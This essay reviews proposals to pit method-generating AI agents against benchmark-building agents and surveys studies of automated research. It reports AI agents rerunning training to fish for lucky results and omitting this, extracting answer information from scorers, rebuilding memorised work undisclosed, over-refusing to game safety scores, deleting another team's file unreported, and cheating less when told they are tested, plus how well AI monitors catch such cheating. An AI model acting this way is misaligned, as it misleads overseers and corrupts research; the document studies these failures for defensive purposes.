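# Method-proposing AIs against benchmark-building AIs as a check on automated research

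## What the arrangement is and why it is proposed

An adversarial split divides research by AI between two groups of AI agents with opposed rewards. *Method generators* propose new methods, and *benchmark builders* design the tasks, data and grading for the tests that those methods must pass. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. The contest is meant to keep the method generators' claims honest when there are far too many for people to check.

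Automated research already produces a large number of claims, many of them false. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger tying 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers following up work by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

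### The basic terms, in one example

In automated research, AI agents carry out the research cycle with little human help. In a typical example, which Anthropic described in August 2026, each automated researcher searches the literature, proposes a method for fixing a fault in a model, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looks at the scores and repeats the process.

For example, an agent might report that its new training recipe cuts a language model's false answers by 20%. That figure depends on a *benchmark*, a collection of problems with a rule for scoring performance on them, such as 1,000 factual questions and a count of the false answers. It also depends on a *baseline*, the existing method that the new one must beat. If a model trained with the old recipe gives 250 false answers and one trained with the new recipe gives 200, the reduction is 20%.

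The agent probably reached 200 through many rounds of changing the recipe, training a model, counting the false answers, and keeping the change if the count fell. This is called *hill-climbing*. It is a reasonable way to improve a recipe, but after a few hundred steps the recipe is partly fitted to these 1,000 questions rather than to factual questions in general. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a keynote to a 2026 conference on software testing, Böhme points out that a tool's score can rise on the benchmark its makers keep using while it stays flat or falls on a hidden benchmark made in the same way. The usual remedy is a *held-out test* of another 1,000 questions that the agent never sees while it develops the recipe.

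A held-out test does little against *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose the new recipe teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to anything difficult. False answers fall as much on the hidden questions as on the visible ones, because the flaw is in the scoring rule. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) discusses a similar problem with a speed benchmark that times a small piece of graphics-chip code in isolation on a fixed input. An agent can game it with code that appears fast only in that test. The study's check was to time the code again inside a real training run.

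### What research agents can and cannot do

AI agents do well on tasks where a fixed score defines success, and they already beat human experts on some of them. They do much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The agents did all of the engineering, from debugging rented machines to running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the papers. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from sensible hypotheses, dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, and written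 up weak negative results as findings. Neither score was close to acceptance, though two papers are a small sample and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a narrower test called InnovationEval. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a technique for the later stages of training a model. The target was to match the gain from a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method reached 15% of that gain. Fable 5's method produced no gain. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human paper, scored highest by rebuilding part of the published technique without disclosing this, but it still fell short of the human technique's gain.

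How Sol and Fable 5 reported their work matters more for the adversarial split. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the result; in Fable 5's, the stated purpose of the extra runs is "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the extra runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the measures.

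Picking the best of many runs can inflate a result more than one might expect. In the invented case, suppose that repeated training with the *old* recipe gives 250 false answers on average, with a standard deviation of 14 from run to run. The best of 20 such runs will typically give about 224. That is a 10% improvement, half of what the agent claimed, without any change to the recipe.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked for reward hacking and found no significant case of it. Their agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had padded its score for Epoch AI, also tended to drop such claims when they used it to repeat one of the experiments. With so few runs, the difference from Epoch AI's result could be chance. But it may well be because Epoch AI's agents were trying to beat a score, while the agents in the two case studies had to answer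 a question and satisfy a sceptical reviewer.

### One round of the contest

A round begins when the method generator submits its method as runnable code, along with its claim (20% fewer false answers) and the conditions under which that claim should hold, such as factual questions in English and models below a certain size. Nobody may change the method after that. Otherwise the generator could patch each weakness as the tests revealed it, and the result would again reflect the tests more than the method.

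The benchmark builder then studies the frozen recipe and designs tests for it. If the recipe favours short answers, the builder might write questions that need long ones. It might also count refusals separately in case the recipe uses the "I don't know" trick. Its tasks must fall within the stated conditions, and each needs a *reference solution*, a worked answer that shows the task can be solved.

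Next, two models take the new tests, one trained with the old recipe and one with the new. The generator gains if the new recipe still gives about a fifth fewer false answers, and the builder gains if that advantage disappears on fair tests. A builder rewarded only for failures would write impossible questions, so the scoring rule has to reward tests that stump the current models, "but not all to the same degree", as Smith (2012) puts it in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*.

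After each round, the generator receives the used tests for development, and the builder moves on to the next recipe with a record of which attacks worked.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) ran a contest much like this one, described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. "Builders" made language-processing systems, and "breakers" tried to find the systems' limits. (In this report, the builders make the benchmarks instead.) After seeing how the systems did on some development data, the breakers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. One pair was "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", where a crude system may read "mad" as a complaint. Breakers had to start from sentences that the organisers supplied, which kept the tests within reach of the systems. Breakers also labelled their own pairs and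 could be tempted to label them wrongly, so the organisers collected labels from crowd workers as a check. Such labels are a simple *anchor*, a set of trusted answers from outside the contest.

### Why not a reviewer, or a secret test?

A second AI could check the research by reading the paper, but it would see only what the paper contains. If an agent trains 20 times and reports the best run, the paper may have no mistake in it. AI reviewers have improved very fast at finding mistakes that are in the paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate public policies and found that the share of errors detected rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months, with the 99% coming from the part of their benchmark with single errors.

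Criticism also has to change what somebody does. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance across some fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A benchmark builder produces a test that anyone can run, and the result does not depend on whether the method generator accepts the criticism. Maier reports a related pattern from the 936-agent experiment, where agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

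The main alternative is a fixed hidden test. An organisation writes one test, keeps it secret and scores every method on it. This takes little work, treats all methods alike and involves no second AI that might cheat. If the questions are a random sample of the ones people care about, the score also estimates how well a method does on such questions in general, which the score on an adversarial test does not. If an adversarial test finds ten questions that a new method gets wrong, we know the method can fail, but not whether it fails on 1% of ordinary questions or on half of them.

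People write a fixed test before the methods it will judge exist. Böhme compares a benchmark to a test suite published with the specification of an internet protocol and expected to find the bugs in every future program that implements the protocol. A fixed test also becomes less useful over time, because each reported score reveals a little about the questions and every later method can exploit any fault in the scoring rule. The choice between a fixed test and an adversarial builder therefore depends largely on whether people can predict how methods will fail. They probably cannot when the methods come from agents that will do whatever raises their score. Researchers can still use both approaches, since a hidden random sample is better for measuring the size of a gain and an adversarial builder is better for finding where the gain breaks down.

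### Who argues for adversarial testing

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents have made plausible analyses very easy to produce, but that a plausible analysis of one dataset verifies very little. To show this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. Agent A was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and it did (p = 0.0006). Agent B was told to find no link, and it did too (p = 0.855). The demonstration is somewhat weaker than it looks, because A's estimate, in the same units, falls just inside B's 95% confidence interval. B made the result less precise more than it contradicted it. Still, each agent reached the conclusion it was told to reach, using choices that an epidemiologist could defend.

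As a remedy, Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard, under which a result is incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Scientists always knew they should do this but mostly lacked the resources. If agents can analyse data with almost no effort, they argue, agents can also attempt refutations with almost no effort, and leaving them out becomes hard to excuse. They worry most about fields such as medicine, where an agent can reanalyse old data endlessly but cannot run the experiment that would settle the matter. This is less of a problem for research on AI methods, because an agent can run a new test of a training recipe on a computer.

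Böhme reaches a similar position from software testing, where practitioners assume that a program has bugs and look for them. In the keynote, Böhme asks researchers to treat new methods the same way, by looking for the point where a method stops working and mapping the conditions under which it outperforms alternatives. One example is AI systems that detect security flaws. Böhme's group examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found that nobody could tell from a function alone whether it made the program vulnerable. High scores on those datasets must therefore have come from something other than recognising vulnerabilities. Böhme argues that it is time to automate attempts to falsify a paper's main claims, now that coding agents are available.

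Fa and Culjak would have the agent that wrote the analysis also criticize it, and Böhme asks for better habits and tools. Neither proposal gives separate parties opposed rewards. In the InnovationEval transcripts, agents knew what was wrong with their results and left it out, which is a reason to doubt self-criticism in particular. The opposed roles come from Smith, who suggested in 2012 that researchers or their programs should compete as makers of models and makers of tests. Smith listed collusion and cheating among the open questions.

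Two recent systems give such roles to AI. In *AlphaLab* (2026), one agent builds the evaluation, a critic that doesn't share its context audits it for errors, and a third agent runs automated tests on it. All of this happens before the research starts, so the checks cover the evaluation but not any finished method. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators improve together, though the team calls this work preliminary. The full arrangement, with separate AI agents on both sides, frozen methods and opposed rewards, is a proposal assembled from these parts and seems to have no single original source.

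### Three failures that the contest would have to catch

Machine learning already had a long record of false claims of progress when people did all the work, and three kinds are common. One is the *weak baseline*. The old recipe may have given 250 false answers only because the agent trained it for half as long as the new one or never tuned its settings. A builder would have to rerun the old recipe with the same care as the new one.

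A *dataset artifact* is an accidental pattern in the test data that lets a method score well without the intended ability. If the right answer to most of the yes-or-no questions is "no", a method that makes the model say "no" more often will reduce its false answers without teaching it anything. The benchmark builder then needs questions on which following the pattern gives the wrong answer.

The last is *saturation*, where the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If the old recipe had given only ten false answers in 1,000, a 20% cut would change the result on only two questions, and the builder's job would be to write harder questions that still have a right answer.

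## What AI method generators do with a fixed benchmark

In 2026 Anthropic published two large experiments in which method generators worked against fixed benchmarks, with no benchmark builder. An adversarial split takes more resources to run than a fixed benchmark, so it is worth using only if it catches something that a good fixed benchmark misses.

### Nine agents against one score

In the first experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find the best way to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that often gives wrong labels. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AIs that are smarter than they are. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The three datasets all consisted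 of two-way judgements: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is right, and whether a program is right.

The measure was *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's improvement over its teacher divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 75% with only the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

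Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat dataset, and the best method reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same dataset for five days and reached 0.97. Their work took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000. Each agent worked in its own closed computing environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its student's predictions to a remote service that returned the score. Starting each agent in a different, loosely described research direction helped a lot. Without that, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions.

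The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede turned the test set into a development set. The 0.97 therefore measures how high agents can score on this benchmark. To learn how good the methods were, the researchers had to test them elsewhere.

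Two methods that the agents had found on the chat data were then applied to maths and coding, with changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The top-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the guesses the strong model makes before training, which are much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Anthropic's production training system with Claude Sonnet 4. The method asks the untrained strong model to judge each example, wording the question several ways, then uses the answers to estimate where the weak teacher tends to be wrong and corrects the labels before training. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. On production data, the strong model's preference for one reply over another before training was too weak to correct the labels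 much. The researchers tried only one way of asking for this preference and suspect it was the wrong one, so the method may still scale despite this one failure. Even so, a method generator that has already scored 0.97 has no incentive to look for failures like this.

### Shortcuts that a second test also missed

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove accidental patterns from the data. In the coding dataset, for example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well by calling all the hard ones wrong. But the agents found other patterns. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so a method could label solutions by counting answers. Several language models had written the programs in the coding data, and the agents worked out how to group the programs by model and which groups were more often correct.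 Both patterns are dataset artifacts, and a method that uses them needs neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's knowledge of maths or code.

Each dataset came with an *out-of-distribution* test, whose examples deliberately differ from the training data. For maths, the training problems came from a large collection and the test problems from a US competition. For code, the test problems were harder than the training problems. Methods that used the shortcuts also passed these tests.

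The out-of-distribution tests probably missed the shortcuts because they changed the problems but not the way answers were collected. When many models attempt a competition problem, the most common answer is still likely to be correct, and a program's style still reveals which model wrote it. An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut depends on something the test changed, and nobody knew about these shortcuts when they chose what to change.

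The agents cheated in other ways, including picking lucky training runs and extracting information about the answers from the scoring service. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched one loophole the agents found another. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on datasets not used in the search. They also conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations, which is the benchmark builder's job.

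### Several benchmarks at once

Anthropic's second experiment, from August 2026, was much harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten *alignment failures*. These are ways a model behaves against its developers' wishes, including sycophancy (giving way to a user's false belief), deception, hallucination and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model.

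Every failure had three to five benchmarks with different sources or framings. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. Its overall score was the *geometric mean* of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. An agent therefore gains nothing from a trick that works on only two benchmarks out of three. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three benchmarks gets 40% under either average.

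The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw a test example. Before each training run, an AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agents also had to write up each method before they knew its result. Another benchmark stayed hidden on a user account that only the evaluator could read. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model over several turns. An AI judge then grades the worst thing the model did.

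On all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The Petri audits also showed an improvement in almost every case. The audits are stronger evidence for the methods the researchers finally reported, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and never used Petri to select methods. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

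Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

### One benchmark was not enough

To find out whether the number of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran the search again and scored one team on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in the text it is reading. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests that the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

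That result rests on one team, but a larger run on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) had the same outcome. Three teams each tried to improve scores on a different jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. The median agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then tried each team's best method on the three tests not used to develop it, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

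Single benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing more. Chen and colleagues separately checked whether models still answered harmless requests. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed this check closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. A real search thus produced the same "I don't know" trick as the invented training recipe.

This problem appeared again when twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, scored by Petri. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but its model had begun to refuse harmless requests, and every method that scored in between failed for the same reason. Without the check for these refusals, the agents' best result would have been a model that looked safe because it refused harmless requests. The researchers had added the check in advance because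 they expected this.

### What the capability check let through

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a method had damaged the model's general abilities. They used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of the three sets was entirely below the original model's.

That rule is lenient. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends more than six points either way, so the score has to fall by about 13 points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

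Some declines stayed below that threshold. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and maths fell by 10 points in one. Each drop passed because it was within the noise for a single model, but a fall in instruction-following across all ten methods is unlikely to be chance. The methods very probably make models somewhat worse at following instructions. A benchmark builder rewarded for finding such damage could have settled this with a larger sample of questions.

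It is also unclear how much real improvement the agents made near the top of the leaderboard. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, a method from the middle improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. In the upper half of the leaderboard, the agents may have been fitting the benchmarks, or they may have kept making real progress too slowly for the audit to detect, but four methods per failure are too few to tell which.

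One result is more encouraging about scale than April's failed transfer. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the agent was optimizing the Petri score in this run, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

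### How much cheating the monitors miss

After the main August runs, an AI monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and a second model reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

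How much to trust the 2.4% depends on how well AI monitors read long records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that also had agents build benchmarks, measured this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. Every record contains reward hacking. In 41, the agent cheated unprompted. For the other 128, the researchers had an AI insert a cheat into an honest record and alter the later output to match. They planted cheats because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it.

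A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, one of which is a cheat. The monitor has to identify the cheating commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 72.6% of them on average, though about 30% of the commands it flagged were not cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many of the cheats, but almost half of the commands it flagged were not cheats.

Naming the exact command is harder than noticing that something in a run is wrong, so these figures probably understate how often a monitor would notice a cheat. HackBench has no records of honest runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. If the August monitor missed a quarter of the cheats, the true number would be about 52 instead of 39, which is still only about 3% of the methods. Which cheats the monitor misses matters more than how many, because one that wins the leaderboard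 does more harm than fifty that fail.

Monitors do better on small, clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. An AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

Monitors do much worse when they have only the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which go from an idea to a finished paper without help. The researchers invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have met it in training, and looked for four faults:

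- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** Each system had to pick four of twenty datasets with disguised names. The systems favoured those on which earlier methods already scored well, or took the first few on the list.
- **Leaking test data into training.** Neither system peeked at the test data. Both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of what they had, and their papers didn't mention it.
- **Misusing metrics.** Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse, but the choice of metric could depend on the order in which the instructions listed them, and sometimes a system replaced the metric it had been told to use.
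- **Selecting results afterwards.** Both systems decided which experiments to report with an internal score that had access to test results. They favoured experiments that did well on the test, even when results on the training or development data were weak.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such faults. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better.

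### What the December 2026 figures measured

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports used data from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists this score for 20 models.

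*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan counts both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to get a job done as cheating. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

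These figures compare companies at one moment, so they don't show by themselves that cheating has fallen over time. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The two sets of tasks are too different to say whether anything improved in between.

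A low rate of shortcuts may also depend on the model knowing that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

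On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan had reported the same rate for both. A cheating rate seems to depend as much on the scenarios as on the model. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss because the numbers it gave when describing its solutions differed from those in its code, which in automated research would amount to a false methods section.

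### What a well-built fixed suite already achieves

Much of the cheating in automated research depends on how loose the evaluation is. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with a pilot in which agents tried to improve on published results in 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks, using the original papers, code and data. In 5 of the 12, the agents seriously gamed the evaluation. They reported results on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to guide their choices, changed the metric, or wrote the final outputs straight into the code. The original materials made this easy because scientific code often lacks a clearly defined metric or a fixed split between training and test data.

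The researchers then rebuilt the tests. For each task, they reproduced the published result, set a fixed data split and moved the test data out of the agents' reach. One AI ran the submitted models on the hidden data, and another audited the record of each run. On each of 20 benchmarks, at least one of four agents beat the best published result, and the auditor flagged no run for misconduct.

HackBench is a reason not to treat the auditor's clean result as proof that nobody cheated. But the same kind of auditor had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with its verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, largely through routine engineering such as tuning the learning rate and enlarging the model.

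Building suites like this takes a lot of human work. Of 497 benchmarks from one conference, only 10 passed the selection for Zhong and colleagues' suite. For the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before admitting it. AI can do part of this work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws found in past cases of reward hacking and introduces BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for ways to exploit a benchmark.

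An adversarial split has to improve on a suite with several benchmarks, hidden data and an independent evaluator. With such a suite, agents can already produce methods that hold up on unseen tests and on larger models. But this doesn't work for failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and people have to anticipate each trick. The check on refusals worked because somebody expected models to refuse more, but nobody expected agents to count which answer was most common.

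A fair trial would be to give a benchmark builder the ten reported methods from August and count the faults it finds that the hidden benchmarks and Petri missed. The drop in instruction-following would be a good first target, since there are already signs of it in the published numbers.

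## Checking a claimed gain against stronger baselines

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, the agents scored 0.97, while the best published method that people had tuned scored 0.23. Nobody knows how much of that gap would remain if agents had also spent 800 hours tuning the published methods. A claimed gain is the difference between two scores, so a baseline score that is five points too low inflates it as much as a method score that is five points too high. A method generator has a strong incentive to fix problems in its own method but none to fix problems in the baseline.

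### How weak baselines have produced false gains

The most common cause is unequal tuning. Most methods have *hyperparameters*, which are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's parameters). A researcher may try fifty combinations for a new method but run the old method only once, with the settings from its original paper.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed how much a strong baseline matters. They automatically tuned the LSTM, a network design from 1997, along with newer designs that had better published results. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard set of news text, the published scores for two newer designs were 65.4 and 64.0, while the tuned LSTM reached 58.3 at about the same size.

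Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found much the same for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018). A GAN learns to make images by training against a second network that tries to tell the generated images from real ones. The researchers tried 100 random settings for each of seven versions of the GAN on four datasets. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar quality, and none was consistently better than the original 2014 version.

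Papers sometimes give a new method a bigger network or more computing power than the baselines. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but some had also switched to a stronger network. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning, the improvement over the old methods was marginal at best.

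A comparison can also leave out the strongest baseline. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers reporting that machine learning solved the equations of fluid flow better than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough neural network with a slow, precise solver, although the solver would also have been faster at lower precision.

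The last cause is luck in the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the model's starting parameters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average scores differed so much (p = 0.0016) that a reader would have taken them for results from two different algorithms.

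Large language models have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change they had made to the data or training recipe, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The share of the reasoning that was in Greek didn't change between seeds, so the number of runs needed to support a claim depends on the metric.

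### Re-tests of optimizers and reasoning methods

An *optimizer* is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Claims about new optimizers have a poor record. One from 2019, LAMB, was supposed to beat the standard optimizer, Adam, when each batch is very large, and several companies' training software included it. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), researchers tuned Adam properly and got a lower training loss than LAMB's at the same batch size, 1.277 against 1.342. (Loss measures a model's prediction error.)

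Language models are now mostly trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and many papers have claimed that a newer optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues re-tested ten rivals in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned every optimizer one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. Then they estimated how much more data AdamW would need to match each rival's loss. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

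Much of the claimed speedup came from a badly chosen learning rate for AdamW. Several papers had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, and for a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for both optimizers is also unfair, because the best settings can differ between them. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, works best at about 0.6 for the rival Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

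Claimed gains in reasoning have also often failed to hold up when re-tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested models trained with reinforcement learning to improve their maths. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On small tests like this, the standard deviation of a single model's score across random seeds was 5 to 15 points, so the researchers averaged ten attempts per model. The Open-RS series had reported large gains over its starting model. In the re-test, the starting model scored 28.7 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, and none of the gains was statistically significant. But DeepScaleR, which began from the same model, scored 37.0 and also outscored it on the following year's competition.

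For some other models the gain was real, but a better model was already available. Reinforcement learning raised one maths model's score from 64.3 to 79.4 on a set of 500 problems. The model's developer had already released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developer or independent testers had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when the starting model was tested properly. The training may have taught these models mainly to put their answers in the expected format, which a better prompt could also have achieved.

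A baseline can be wrong even when everybody follows the published recipe. The usual way to train a reasoning model is to have it imitate worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Newer methods mix the two stages, and many papers reported that mixing was better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in widely used training software. The worse one, introduced in September 2024, made the optimizer use only the first part of each batch. It lowered the baselines' scores but not those of the new methods, which ran on different software.

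Fixing both bugs raised the average score of the imitation stage alone from 48.3 to 54.0. The full two-stage recipe then scored 57.0 on six maths tests, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Outside maths, one mixed method stayed ahead, by 62.5 to 59.9. Equal tuning would not have exposed the bugs, because even twenty trials in the broken software would all have scored too low. Finding them required running the baseline in a second, independently written program.

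### Other baselines that were too weak

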